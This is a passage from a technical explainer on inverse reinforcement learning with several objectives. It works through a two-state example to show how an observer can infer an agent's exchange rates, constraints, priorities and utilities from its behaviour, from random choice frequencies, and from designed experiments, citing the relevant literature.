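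Fitting a fixed reward to such an agent can also rule out its true reward. In an example from Çelikok and colleagues, a ship's captain values three ports at 10, 5 and 1 and shark-infested water at −100. The direct route to the best port passes close to the sharks. The captain finds precise steering mentally demanding and expects to make mistakes, and so takes a safer route to the second-best port. Under the captain's true reward, the standard model predicts the direct route. The set of rewards consistent with the behaviour under that model therefore excludes the true reward, and recording more of the same behaviour won't change that.

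### Weights from first-order conditions

Some methods recover weights from gradients, without comparing the agent's policy with every alternative. *Inverse multiobjective optimization* (Gebken and Peitz, 2019) infers unknown objectives from decisions. It uses the fact that at a Pareto-optimal point of a smooth problem, there are non-negative weights, summing to 1, for which the weighted sum of the objectives' gradients is zero. Points that aren't Pareto-optimal can also satisfy this condition.

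Even a Pareto-optimal policy may not maximise the objectives' weighted sum under the weights that the method returns. The agent from the previous section can't tell its two choices apart, so it goes left with probability p each time and earns (p², (1 − p)²). At p = 0.5, a small increase in p raises objective 1 exactly as fast as it lowers objective 2, so the gradients cancel at equal weights and the method returns equal weights. But under those weights, p = 0.5 is the worst policy available, scoring 0.25, while p = 0 and p = 1 each score 0.5.

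These weights can still be correct as a local exchange rate. If the agent maximises V1 × V2, its best choice is p = 0.5, where its local exchange rate is 1. But the weights don't measure how much the agent cares about each objective overall. At p = 0.7 the agent earns (0.49, 0.09), which favours objective 1, yet the first-order condition puts 70% of the weight on objective 2. To find out whether the agent could be maximising the weighted sum, the observer has to compare the sum under the agent's policy with the sum under policies further away.

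First-order conditions don't help with P4, because there are no small changes between four separate policies. The observer can still test particular utility functions. For example, V1ᵃ × V2ᵇ with positive powers can't explain the choice of P4, since P4 would beat P1 only if b were greater than a, and would beat P2 only if b were less than about 0.37a.

### Constraints

An agent may maximise objective 1 while requiring at least c of objective 2. If c is above 2 but no higher than 2.5, P1 fails the requirement and P4 is the best policy that meets it. Conversely, an agent that maximises objective 2 while requiring at least c of objective 1 chooses P4 if c is above 6.5 but no higher than 10.

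If the agent can randomise, each constraint has a Lagrange multiplier λ, which is the amount of objective 1 the agent loses per unit increase in c. The constrained choice also maximises V1 + λ × V2, so the multiplier acts as an exchange rate. In the two-state problem it takes these values:

| Required amount of objective 2 | Agent's return | Multiplier |
|---|---|---|
| Less than 2 | (12.5, 2) | 0 |
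| Between 2 and 8 | (14.5 − c, c) | 1 |
| Between 8 and 8.5 | (46.5 − 5c, c) | 5 |

An agent that requires at least 1 unit of objective 2 gets 2 units from P1. The constraint is slack (it doesn't affect the choice), so its multiplier is 0. The agent appears not to care about objective 2, but it might give up almost all of objective 1 to avoid falling below the minimum.

Suppose the observer sees a return of (10, 4.5). The agent could have an exchange rate of exactly 1, or it could require 4.5 units of objective 2. The observer can't tell which is true from one observation, but the two kinds of agent would respond differently if gaining a unit of objective 2 in s0 meant giving up slightly more of objective 1. The agent with a fixed rate of 1 would stop making that trade, while the constrained agent would give up more of objective 1 to keep its 4.5 units.

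*Identifiability and Generalizability in Constrained Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2023) proves that the constrained and unconstrained problems have the same solution if the agent's objective includes a strictly convex penalty, which makes the best policy unique, and if some policy meets the constraints with room to spare. Without the penalty, the unconstrained problem can have extra solutions. At a rate of 1, for example, P1 is as good as (10, 4.5) but earns only 2 units of objective 2. Someone who learned the rate from a constrained agent and then optimised with it could therefore break the constraint.

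Ignoring a constraint can also distort the inferred reward. In one example, an agent receives a bonus for randomness and chooses between actions worth 0 and 2. Without a constraint, it would take the better action 88% of the time, but a rule caps this at 75%. An observer who doesn't know about the cap infers a difference in reward of about 1.10 instead of 2. An observer who knows about the cap can conclude only that the difference is at least 1.10. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour show that only active constraints, which the agent meets with nothing to spare, widen the range of rewards consistent with the behaviour in this way.

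Constraints can also forbid certain states. *Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning* presents a method that infers forbidden states and individual weights together. The test used 20 recorded routes across a small grid, half from an agent that liked grass and half from one that liked rocks. The method correctly identified the water as forbidden, but it also marked some ordinary squares that neither agent had visited because both had better places to go. An agent's avoidance of a square is good evidence that the square is forbidden only if the agent had a strong reason to enter it.

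### Strict priorities

An agent with strict priorities compares policies on its most important objective and uses the next one only to break ties. If objective 2 comes first, the agent chooses P3 in the two-state problem, as does an agent with any exchange rate above 5. The observed choice therefore doesn't show whether the agent has strict priorities or a high exchange rate.

No finite exchange rate can represent strict priorities in general. An agent with a rate of 1,000 would give up 0.001 units of objective 2 for 2 units of objective 1, but an agent that puts objective 2 first would refuse. *Issues with Value-Based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning* (Vamplew, Watkins and colleagues, 2024) notes that it may be impossible for any single score, even a nonlinear one, to represent this ordering. If both returns can take any value in a range, each level of objective 2 would need its own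 interval of scores to rank the different amounts of objective 1, but there are more levels than non-overlapping intervals on the number line.

People rarely care about every tiny difference, so in *Inferring Lexicographically-Ordered Rewards from Preferences*, Hüyük, Zame and van der Schaar (2022) add a tolerance for each objective. The agent usually ignores differences smaller than the tolerance and moves on to the next objective. Their method infers the objectives, their order and the tolerances from pairwise comparisons, allowing for inconsistent answers. They treat constraints as a special case in which meeting the constraint comes first.

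A tolerance can explain the choice of P4. Suppose objective 1 comes first and the agent ignores differences of up to 3 units. P4 is only 2.5 units behind P1 on objective 1, so the agent treats them as equal and chooses P4 for its extra half-unit of objective 2. The agent rules out P2 and P3 because they are more than 3 units behind P1 on objective 1.

The observer now has several explanations for P4, but they don't all make the same prediction about what the agent would choose if P4 were unavailable.

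| Rule | Values that explain P4 | Choice without P4 |
|---|---|---|
| Chebyshev, ideal point (12.5, 8.5) | w2/w1 from 0.38 to 1 | P1 below a ratio of 0.92, P2 above |
| Chebyshev, ideal point (15, 10) | w2/w1 from 0.63 to 1.13 | P1 below a ratio of 1.06, P2 above |
| Most of objective 1, with at least c of objective 2 | c above 2, up to 2.5 | P2 |
| Most of objective 2, with at least c of objective 1 | c above 6.5, up to 10 | P1 |
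| Objective 1 first, with a tolerance | tolerance from 2.5 to just under 3.5 | P1 |

A single further choice would therefore rule out some of these rules, but wouldn't settle on one.

### Utility of the average or average utility

So far, the agent has judged a policy by its average returns. It might instead judge the outcome of each run and average those judgements. If G is the return vector from a single run, the two scores are

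utility of expected returns = u(E[G])

expected utility of returns = E[u(G)]

The utility of the average return and the expected utility are the same for a weighted sum but can differ for any other utility. Vamplew and colleagues give an example with three objectives and a utility of twice the first return minus the product of the other two. A gamble pays (7, −1, −5) or (7, −5, −1) with equal probability, and a safe option always pays (8, −3, −3). The gamble's average return is (7, −3, −3), which has a utility of 14 − 9 = 5. But each of its outcomes has a utility of 14 − 5 = 9, so its expected utility is 9. The safe option has a utility of 7 by either measure. An agent that maximises the utility of its average return therefore chooses the safe option, and one that maximises expected utility chooses the gamble.

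As in Deep Sea Treasure, the right score depends on whether single runs or averages over many runs matter. Vamplew and colleagues suggest using expected utility for a patient choosing a treatment, where the single outcome matters, and the utility of expected returns for a delivery company, where the average matters.

An agent's behaviour may not match the score its designer had in mind. Vamplew and colleagues trained a standard learning algorithm on this example, aiming to maximise expected utility. At learning rates of 0.7 or below, all but one run ended up choosing the safe option, because the algorithm stored only average returns. An observer who assumed the agent maximised expected utility would infer the wrong utility function.

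Agents that maximise expected utility may also need to remember what they have already earned. Lazzati and Metelli (2024), in *Learning Utilities from Demonstrations in Markov Decision Processes*, give the example of choosing between a certain €50 and a gamble that pays €150 or nothing. They expect most people to take the €50 if they have earned nothing, but to gamble if they already have €1,000. They asked 15 members of their lab what they would do in a five-step problem, and 10 gave answers that depended on earlier winnings. An observer who didn't record the winnings might mistake such choices for random behaviour.

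Each choice between gambles constrains the utility function U. Suppose the €150 gamble pays off half the time and U(0) = 0. Choosing the €50 then implies that U(50) is at least half of U(150). In a deterministic environment with a single reward, behaviour reveals nothing about U, because every increasing utility function favours the largest total. Lazzati and Metelli prove that even in an environment with randomness, one policy can fit many utility functions. If there are at least three states, two actions and two steps, an observer who saw every optimal deterministic policy for every possible set of transition probabilities and rewards could identify U, once its scale is fixed. No observer could collect that much data, but the result shows that the ambiguity can be removed in principle.

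### When a single reward is enough

Inverse reinforcement learning usually looks for a single reward, so it matters whether the rules in this section can be rewritten as one. A scalar Markovian reward is a single number that depends only on the current state and action. Skalse and Abate (2024) prove in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* that such a reward can express a multi-objective task only if the task amounts to maximising a weighted sum of the objectives.

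An agent that ranks policies by their lower return shows why. In the two-state problem, the lower returns are 2 for P1, 6.5 for P2, 4 for P3 and 2.5 for P4. The agent prefers P4 to P1, and these policies differ only in s1, so a reward would have to favour a1 there. The agent also prefers P2 to P3, which differ only in s1 too, so the reward would have to favour a0 there. No reward based on the state and action can do both.

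The theorem depends on what counts as expressing a task. Skalse and Abate require the reward to rank all policies correctly, because learning algorithms often fail to find the best policy in complex environments and have to choose among imperfect ones. If the reward only has to make one deterministic policy optimal, the made-up reward that restates the policy always works, even for P4.

An observer usually sees which policy an agent chooses, but not how it ranks the others. The agent that ranks policies by the lower of their two returns chooses P2, a choice that fits any exchange rate from 1 to 5. Finding weights that fit one chosen policy therefore doesn't show that the agent uses a weighted sum.

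Skalse and Abate also identify exceptions in which the other rules can be reduced to a single reward. A constraint can be reduced this way if every policy meets it or if none does, and ranking by the lowest return can be reduced if the same objective always has the lowest return. Strict priorities can be reduced if the objectives all rank policies in the same way or in exactly opposite ways, ignoring any objectives that rank all policies equally.

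They prove a similar result for utility functions applied to the return of each run. If the discount factor is at least 0.5 and two rewards rank every possible sequence of states and actions in the same way, their returns can differ only by a positive scale factor and a constant. So no Markovian reward can reproduce a standard risk-averse utility, such as the logarithm of the return, for every sequence. The theorem includes sequences that can't occur in a particular environment. In a tree-shaped environment, where each state can be reached by only one path, a designer can build the utility into the final rewards if all the reward comes at the end. But the designer would need to know the environment in detail, and the resulting reward might not produce the same behaviour in another environment.

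## Using random choices to pin the weights down

Suppose an agent in the two-state problem takes a0 on 73.1% of its visits to s0 and a1 on 32.1% of its visits to s1. An observer who assumes perfect optimality will find no exchange rate that fits, because the agent uses both actions in both states. But if the agent is merely more likely to take better actions, the observer can learn more from these percentages than from a perfect optimiser's choices. Always taking a0 in s0 would show that a0 is at least as good as a1 there, while taking it 73.1% of the time also gives an idea of how much better it is.

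### From frequencies to weights

The usual model for such behaviour is an entropy-regularised agent, which maximises its score plus a bonus for randomness. At each step the bonus is the temperature τ times the entropy of the agent's action probabilities, −Σ π(a | s) log π(a | s), where log is the natural logarithm. With two actions, the entropy is 0 if the agent always takes the same one and about 0.69 if it takes each with probability 1/2.

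Let Q(s, a) be the agent's score from taking a in s and then following its policy, including all future bonuses. Cao and colleagues show that the best policy is

π(a | s) = exp(Q(s, a)/τ) / Σ exp(Q(s, a′)/τ)

where the sum covers every action a′ available in s. This is the softmax formula. It gives every action some chance, and as τ falls towards 0 the agent approaches a perfect optimiser. Dividing the probability of one action by that of another removes the denominator, so

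log [π(a | s) / π(a′ | s)] = [Q(s, a) − Q(s, a′)] / τ

The left side is called the log-odds. At a temperature of 1, an action that is 1 point better than its only alternative has a probability of 73.1%. A lead of 5 points raises this to 99.3%.

In the two-state problem, only the immediate rewards matter. Choosing a0 over a1 in s0 changes them by (−4, 4), and choosing a1 over a0 in s1 changes them by (−5, 1). The log-odds of these choices are log(0.731/0.269) = 1 and log(0.321/0.679) = −0.75, which gives two equations:

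−4 w1 + 4 w2 = 1 × τ

−5 w1 + w2 = −0.75 × τ

Subtracting four times the second equation from the first leaves 16 w1 = 4τ, so w1 is 0.25τ, w2 is 0.5τ, and the exchange rate is exactly 2. The agent's more common action in each state is the one P2 takes, but knowing P2 alone would only have narrowed the rate to between 1 and 5.

The temperature cancels out of the exchange rate, but the observer can't separate it from the overall size of the weights. Suppose a second agent takes a0 in s0 88.1% of the time and a1 in s1 18.2% of the time. Both of its log-odds are twice the first agent's, so its exchange rate is also 2. It might care twice as much about both objectives as the first agent does, or care the same amount and have half the temperature. *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (van der Laan, Bibaut and Kallus, 2026) sets the temperature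 to 1 for this reason and reports rewards in those units, which is standard practice. Weights reported this way can't be compared between agents, but their ratios can.

### One policy, many rewards

Randomness is much less helpful to an observer who doesn't know the objectives. Cao and colleagues prove that such an observer can choose any value function v, which assigns a number to each state, and find exactly one reward that makes the observed policy optimal and gives each state s an optimal score of v(s). (The policy must give every action a positive probability.) The reward is

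f(s, a) = τ log π(a | s) + v(s) − γ × (average of v over the states that a leads to)

No other reward is possible. The optimal score from a state is τ log Σ exp(Q(s, a)/τ), a smoothed maximum of Q over actions. If this equals v(s), the softmax formula becomes π(a | s) = exp((Q(s, a) − v(s))/τ), so Q(s, a) = v(s) + τ log π(a | s). Q(s, a) is also the immediate reward plus the discounted average of v over the next states, so subtracting that average from Q(s, a) shows that the reward is f.

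The proof also has to show that f produces v. Putting f and v into the smoothed maximum gives v(s) + τ log Σ π(a | s), which equals v(s) because the probabilities add up to 1. So v solves the agent's Bellman equation. If a function V also solves it, then the gap V − v in each state is a weighted average of the gaps in the next states, multiplied by γ. The largest gap is therefore at most γ times itself, which is impossible if it is positive. By the same argument, the smallest gap can't be negative, so V and v are the same.

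Here are three rewards that produce the agent's percentages at a temperature of 1:

| v(s0), v(s1) | a0 in s0 | a1 in s0 | a0 in s1 | a1 in s1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | −0.31 | −1.31 | −0.39 | −1.14 |
| 2, 0 | 1.19 | 0.19 | −0.89 | −1.64 |
| 6.29, 6.61 | 2.75 | 1.75 | 3 | 2.25 |

In every row, the gap between the two actions is 1 in s0 and 0.75 in s1. The third row is the reward from weights of 0.25 and 0.5. The first row is the logarithm of the policy. An observer gets it by assuming that the agent ignores the future, and Cao and colleagues say that many methods make this assumption without stating it.

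With n states and k actions, there are n × k unknown rewards. The action probabilities in each state add up to 1, so the policy gives only n × (k − 1) independent numbers. The remaining n unknowns are the values of v. Changing v changes the reward by a potential shaping term, so shaping accounts for all of the ambiguity for an entropy-regularised agent, rather than only part of it as for a perfect optimiser.

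### A rank test for the weights

Known objectives remove most of this freedom. At a given temperature, two weightings w and w′ produce the same policy only if the difference between their rewards,

(w1 − w1′) r1(s, a) + (w2 − w2′) r2(s, a)

is itself a shaping term. The observer can check whether any such pair exists by building a matrix with one row for each action in each state. The first columns contain the rewards on the objectives. Then comes one column for each state x, whose entry is 1 if the row's state is x and 0 otherwise, minus γ times the probability that the row's action leads to x. Every shaping term is a combination of these state columns. With d objectives and n states, the policy determines all the weights, in units of the temperature, if the matrix has rank d + n.

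| Row | Objective 1 | Objective 2 | Column for s0 | Column for s1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a0 in s0 | 1 | 5 | 0.75 | −0.25 |
| a1 in s0 | 5 | 1 | 0.75 | −0.25 |
| a0 in s1 | 10 | 1 | −0.25 | 0.75 |
| a1 in s1 | 5 | 2 | −0.25 | 0.75 |

This matrix has rank 4, the 2 + 2 that the test requires. *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) gives a similar test for two agents in different environments, followed by a least-squares formula for the weights.

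A third objective that gives a reward of 3 in s0 and 0 in s1, whatever the agent does, would fail the test. Every policy has the same return on it, and the rank stays at 4 instead of rising to the required 5. An objective equal to the sum of the other two also leaves the rank at 4. No third objective could pass, because the matrix has only four rows. In general, an observer can recover at most n × (k − 1) weights from one environment, however long the recording is.

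Shehab, Aspeel and colleagues (2024), in *Learning true objectives*, also use linear algebra to characterise what an observer can identify from an entropy-regularised agent in a task of fixed length. Their method can use features of the reward that are known in advance, which correspond to the objectives here. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2026), in *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, extend the result to continuous states and actions. They prove that two weightings lead to the same behaviour exactly when their rewards differ by a shaping term, ignoring differences in situations the agent never encounters. They also prove that the directions in which the weights are ambiguous do not depend on the true weights, so an observer can run the test before collecting any data and drop or merge objectives that fail it.

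### Actions that lead to different states

When actions affect where the agent goes next, the log-odds also depend on future rewards and future bonuses. Rawat and Rust describe a method for handling this that economists have used since the 1990s. The observer first estimates the policy from the frequencies. For each action, the observer then computes the return vector and the expected future entropy from taking that action once and following the estimated policy afterwards. At a temperature of 1, the log-odds of two actions are the weighted difference between their return vectors plus the difference in future entropy. Only the weights are unknown, and they enter linearly.

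Suppose a1 in s0 always kept the agent in s0, and the observed percentages were the same as before. The difference between the return vectors in s0 would be (−2.31, 3.30) instead of (−4, 4), and the entropy correction would be 0.01. The exchange rate would be 1.92, or 1.94 without the correction, so the correction hardly matters here.

The entropy correction matters more when some states offer many more options than others. Imagine two doors with no reward for going through either. The first leads to a room with ten equally good actions, the second to a room with only one, and the task ends after one action in the room. With γ = 0.5 and a temperature of 1, the first door is worth 0.5 × log 10 ≈ 1.15 more, so an entropy-regularised agent chooses it 76% of the time. An observer who forgot the correction would think that the agent liked something about the first room itself.

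An agent whose randomness came from mistakes would have no reason to prefer the room with ten actions, so it would choose each door half the time. Ramachandran and Amir's method, the first Bayesian one for inverse reinforcement learning, uses a softmax formula. According to Rawat and Rust, the method treats random choices as errors and leaves the bonus out of the agent's plans. The two models agree in the two-state problem but can imply different weights in environments where actions lead to states with different numbers of options.

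### How much depends on the noise model

The exchange rate of 2 depends on the temperature being the same in both states. Suppose the agent's choices in s1 are twice as noisy as in s0, perhaps because it has less time to decide there. The second equation becomes −5 w1 + w2 = −1.5τ, where τ is now the temperature in s0. Exactly the same behaviour then gives weights of about 0.44τ and 0.69τ, and an exchange rate of about 1.57.

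More generally, if the temperature in s1 is k times the temperature in s0, the exchange rate is

1 + 4/(1 + 3k)

The rate falls towards 1 as k grows and rises towards 5 as k shrinks towards 0. An observer who knows that better actions are more likely, but not how noisy each state is, therefore gets the same limits of 1 and 5 that P2 gave, and any more precise estimate comes from the noise model.

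| Assumption about the randomness | Exchange rate |
|---|---|
| Softmax, same temperature in both states | 2 |
| Softmax, s1 twice as noisy | 1.57 |
| Softmax, s1 half as noisy | 2.6 |
| Normally distributed disturbances, same size in both states | 1.99 |
| Penalty on squared probabilities, same size in both states | 1.98 |
| Better actions more likely, noise in each state unknown | between 1 and 5 |

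The relative size of the noise in the two states matters a lot here, but its shape makes almost no difference. The shape would matter more if the agent rarely took one of the actions. In their earlier paper on constraints, Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour show that the entropy bonus guarantees every action some probability, but that a penalty on squared probabilities does not. Under that penalty, the agent stops using an action once it is bad enough. The observer then learns only that the gap between the actions is at least a certain size, so the exact equation turns back into an inequality.

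An observer can't tell from the data in the example that the temperatures differ. There are two frequencies and two unknown weights, so for every value of k some pair of weights fits perfectly. A third choice would provide a check. Suppose the agent sometimes reaches a state where it can give up 5 units of objective 1 for 2 units of objective 2, again with no effect on where it goes next. If the temperature is the same everywhere, the weights are 0.25 and 0.5, and the agent will accept 44% of the time. If s1 is twice as noisy as the other two states, the agent will accept 31% of the time. An observer who saw 31% would know that the single-temperature model was wrong, but not which state was the exception.

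There is little reason to expect any simple noise model to hold exactly for people. Skalse and Abate describe the true relationship between human preferences and human behaviour as very complex. A useful report would therefore give the exchange rate under several plausible values of k, along with the evidence for each.

### Unseen reasons in place of randomness

Economists derive the softmax formula without assuming that people prefer to act randomly. In their dynamic discrete choice models, a person always takes the best action, but each action's reward includes a shock that the person sees and the observer doesn't. For example, a driver who usually takes the motorway might avoid it one morning after hearing about an accident on the radio, and the choice would look random to an observer who hadn't heard the report.

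Rust's 1987 version of the model assumes that the shocks are independent and follow a Gumbel distribution, a bell-like curve with a longer tail on the high side. If each action's score is Q plus its own Gumbel shock, the softmax formula gives the exact probability that a given action has the highest score. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL* (Kang, 2026) proves that when the shocks average zero and have a scale of 1, this agent has the same policy and the same Q as an entropy-regularised agent with a temperature of 1, so no recording of states and actions can distinguish them. The difference still matters when judging the agent, because taking the less common action is a good decision if the agent is responding to shocks, but a mistake or a whim if it is entropy-regularised.

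In the economists' account, the temperature also measures the size of the factors that the observer can't see. Using one temperature means assuming that these factors vary equally everywhere. That would be doubtful for a driver who commutes on quiet roads in the morning and through unpredictable traffic in the evening. The factors may also not be independent from day to day. Someone with a sore foot may avoid walking routes all week, and the model would treat each day as separate evidence of a dislike of walking. Rawat and Rust call the distribution and the independence assumption restrictive, but say that both make the computations much easier.

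### Anchor actions and their cost

Economists who don't know the form of the reward need another way to remove the n free numbers. Kang describes a solution by Magnac and Thesmar, who proved in 2002 that it is enough to know the reward of one action in each state, called the anchor action. If that reward is 0, the value function at a temperature of 1 satisfies

v(s) = γ × (average of v over the states that the anchor leads to) − log π(anchor | s)

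The observer can solve this equation from the policy and the transition probabilities alone, and then use v to find the reward of every other action. In Rust's study of when to replace bus engines, the anchor is replacing the engine, and the cost of replacement is part of the model's specification. Rawat and Rust describe a 2026 study by Lee and colleagues of people reading serialised fiction. The anchor in that study is to stop reading, which has a reward of 0.

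Kang stresses that setting the anchor's reward is a normalisation which doesn't restrict the preferences the model can represent. Rawat and Rust call the same assumption "far from innocuous". These views are compatible because some reward fits the behaviour whatever value the observer gives the anchor. A wrong value therefore never causes a poor fit, but it does cause errors in predictions about a changed environment.

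Suppose an observer of our agent sets the reward for a1 to 0 in both states, when the true rewards are 1.75 in s0 and 2.25 in s1. The observer then infers that the rewards for a0 are 1 in s0 and 0.75 in s1. These normalised rewards make s0 look like the better state, although s1 is better. If the transitions change so that, in s0, a0 always keeps the agent there and a1 always moves it to s1, the normalised rewards predict that the agent will take a0 in s0 75% of the time, while the true rewards predict 69%.

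The result is worse if the observer then uses the two objectives to explain the normalised rewards. Fitting weights to the four rewards by ordinary least squares gives an exchange rate of about 6.7, which is outside the range from 1 to 5. An observer who knows the objectives doesn't need an anchor and should fit the weights directly to the log-odds.

*Statistical analysis of Inverse Entropy-regularized Reinforcement Learning* (Belomestny, Naumov and colleagues, 2025) uses a least-squares rule to choose one reward from all those that fit the agent's behaviour, and proves bounds on the error in estimating it. The chosen reward may be far from the agent's actual one, and the bounds don't cover that difference.

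Comparing two policies in the same environment doesn't require choosing a reward. Van der Laan and colleagues prove that using the logarithm of the agent's policy as the reward gives the correct difference in value between them. In the two-state problem, this makes P2 worth 1.5 more than P1, starting from s0. The weights of 0.25 and 0.5 give the same difference, with P2 scoring 5.625 and P1 scoring 4.125. Van der Laan and colleagues also construct confidence intervals for such comparisons that remain valid in large samples when flexible machine-learning methods estimate the policy and the transitions.

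### How quickly the estimates improve

With 100 visits to each state, the percentages in our example would give a 95% confidence interval for the exchange rate of about 1.5 to 2.5. With 10,000 visits to each, the interval would be about 1.95 to 2.05.

Agents that are too consistent or too random are harder to learn from. At a tenth of the temperature, the agent would take a1 in s0 only about once in 22,000 visits, so the observer would need many visits to measure how close the choice was. At ten times the temperature, both choices would be close to 50/50, and the observer would need about 84 times as many visits for the same precision.

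One common way to estimate the weights is maximum likelihood, which chooses the weights that make the recorded actions most probable. Another is to find weights whose softmax policy earns the same return vector as the agent, here (7.31, 6.55). Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour's 2026 paper shows that the two methods agree when data are unlimited, but can differ on a limited sample if the environment is random. The second method's error function is always bowl-shaped, so a program that keeps moving downhill will reach the best answer. The error function for maximum likelihood may not be bowl-shaped. In one of the paper's examples, two candidate rewards have errors of 1.29 and 1.48, but the reward halfway between them has an error of 1.64, so a program could get stuck on the wrong side of the hump. This can't happen in the two-state problem, because the log-odds depend linearly on the weights.

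For the second method, they prove that the squared error in the weights shrinks in proportion to 1/n, where n is the number of recordings, so four times as many recordings roughly halve the error. When the environment is deterministic and the model is correct, no method can improve on this rate by more than logarithmic factors. Their error measure counts errors more heavily in directions of the weights that affect behaviour more strongly, so an exchange rate that barely affects the agent's choices can remain uncertain even when the overall error is small.

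These methods need the transition probabilities to predict what each action leads to. Rawat and Rust describe a 2025 method by Adusumilli and Eckardt that estimates the weights on known features from recorded transitions, without a model of the environment. It adds a correction to reduce the effect of errors in the early stages on the weights. When a good model exists, methods that use it are more efficient.

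Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour's guarantee also applies when no weights fit the agent under the assumed noise model. The estimate then converges, just as quickly, to the weights whose predicted behaviour is closest to the agent's, which may not be the agent's own weights. In the two-state problem, if an observer assumed equal temperatures when s1 was twice as noisy, their interval for the exchange rate after 10,000 visits to each state would be 1.95 to 2.05, while the true rate was 1.57.

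## Changing the environment to narrow the range

If an agent always follows P2, the observer can infer only that its exchange rate is between 1 and 5, because the environment allows trade-offs only at those two rates. The observer can narrow this range by changing the environment to include a trade-off at a rate of 3.

### Searching by price

In s1, a0 gives a reward of (10, 1) and a1 gives (5, 2). If the observer changes the reward for a0 to (5 + p, 1), an agent that chooses a1 gives up p units of objective 1 to gain one unit of objective 2. The trade-off in s0 is still one unit for one unit, because the agent's actions don't affect where it goes next.

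The observer can now search by halving, offering the price in the middle of the remaining range each time. If the agent's true rate is 2.3, the search goes like this:

| Price offered | Agent's response | Rates that still fit |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | refuses | 1 to 3 |
| 2 | pays | 2 to 3 |
| 2.5 | refuses | 2 to 2.5 |
| 2.25 | pays | 2.25 to 2.5 |
| 2.375 | refuses | 2.25 to 2.375 |

Five choices shrink the range from a width of 4 to a width of 0.125. Five more would bring it below 0.004.

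The observer can narrow the range faster by also changing the exchange rate between the objectives in s0. If a1 gives a reward of (1 + 4p, 1) there, an agent that chooses a0 gives up 4p units of objective 1 to gain 4 units of objective 2, which is again a rate of p. Two rates per environment divide the range into thirds, so five environments leave a width of about 0.016.

Halving is unreliable if the agent makes mistakes, because one wrong answer permanently rules out the true rate. If the agent answers wrongly 5% of the time, the chance of at least one error in five choices is 23%. Offering each price three times and taking the majority answer lowers that chance to about 4%.

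In *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2017), Amin, Jiang and Singh run a similar search in many states at once. A person has an unknown reward θ(s) for being in each state, and the experimenter adds a known task reward R(s). In each state, the person can stay or leave for a reference state where the total reward is 0. Staying shows that θ(s) is at least −R(s), and leaving shows that it is at most −R(s). Each task halves the range of possible values for θ(s) in every state, so the number of tasks needed for an accuracy of ε is of order log(1/ε), however many states there are. The search also recovers the size of θ relative to the task reward, because doubling θ while R stays the same would change the person's choices.

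### Changing where actions lead

An experimenter may be able to change the transitions but not the rewards. Amin and Singh describe a two-stage algorithm for an experimenter who can set any transitions. When the agent's reward depends only on the state, the algorithm recovers it up to scale and shift.

The first stage finds the best and worst states. The experimenter puts the states in pairs and lets the agent either stay in its current state or move to the other one in the pair. Its choice shows which it prefers. One experiment can compare every pair at once and halve the number of candidates for the best state, so with d states the search takes about log₂ d experiments. A second search finds the worst state in the same way.

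The second stage offers the agent a gamble in each remaining state. One action keeps the agent where it is. The other sends it to the worst state with probability α or the best state with probability 1 − α, where it stays forever. Suppose the worst state is worth 0, the best is worth 1 and the current state is worth 0.3. The agent will gamble if its chance of reaching the best state is above 30% and stay if it is below. The experimenter searches for this threshold by repeatedly halving the range of α that could contain it. Each state has its own α, so a single experiment again covers all the states.

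The number of experiments is of order log(d/ε), where d is the number of states and ε is the largest error allowed in any state's standardised reward. With 100 states and ε = 0.01, about 21 experiments are enough, 7 for each of the two searches and 7 for the gambles. Amin and Singh call it unrealistic to expect this much control over an agent's environment.

### Choosing from a limited set of environments

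An observer with less control over the environment may be unable to test part of the range. Suppose the observer of P2 can change only where a1 leads from s1. If a1 always moves the agent to s0, the agent misses some of the high objective 1 rewards in s1 but collects more of objective 2 in s0. Choosing a1 then loses 7.25 units of objective 1 and gains 2 of objective 2, a ratio of about 3.63. Less extreme changes in the same direction give ratios between 3.63 and 5, and changes in the other direction give ratios above 5. If the agent declines a1 even at 3.63, its rate is between 1 and 3.63, and no further experiment of this kind will narrow that range.

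*Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (2026) shows the same kind of limit in two small grids with the same white and grey squares in different layouts. Every reward that fits unlimited feedback from the first grid also fits unlimited feedback from the second, so a reward learned in the first grid works in both. A reward learned in the second can fail in the first, because some rewards that fit the second grid's feedback do not fit the first's.

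Amin and Singh give a greedy algorithm for choosing among a fixed set of environments. For each environment, it finds which of the agent's possible answers would rule out the smallest volume of rewards. It then picks the environment where this guaranteed reduction is largest. With one exchange rate and every price available, this amounts to halving the range.

The guarantee depends on diminishing returns, meaning that an experiment never rules out more rewards after other experiments than it would have without them. Amin and Singh use this to prove that the greedy algorithm needs at most n × ln(V/ε) experiments to come within ε of the reduction that the best possible strategy can guarantee with n experiments, where V is the starting volume. If V is 1 and ε is 0.01, the greedy algorithm needs at most about 46 experiments to come within 0.01 of what the best strategy can guarantee with 10.

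The greedy algorithm was tested in the 10 × 10 mazes where the margin rule, working from a single maze, had an error above 5. This time the experimenter could rearrange the walls between observations. The agent's discount factor was 0.8, and the errors are averages over 20 simulations. After 25 mazes, the better of two methods that chose mazes at random had an error of 0.97. The greedy algorithm reached that error after 16 mazes and 0.27 after 25. The random methods seemed to stop improving, perhaps because more mazes of the typical random kind added no new information.

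These results assume that the experimenter sees the agent's whole policy in each maze. The greedy algorithm was approximate because it chose each maze from 10 random candidates and used 1,000 sampled rewards to estimate the volumes. After 25 mazes, many rewards still fitted the agent's behaviour, so Amin and Singh used Ng and Russell's margin rule to pick one.

Adding walls can narrow the range of possible weights because it changes how far the agent must walk to each square, and the agent's choices then show how it weighs reward against distance. In one of Amin and Singh's illustrations, the agent goes to square y when y is at most 4 steps away and x is at least 11. With a discount factor of 0.8 per step, the extra 7 steps reduce the value of x to 0.8⁷, or 21%, of what it would be at the same distance as y. Staying at y must therefore be worth at least about a fifth as much as staying at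 x.

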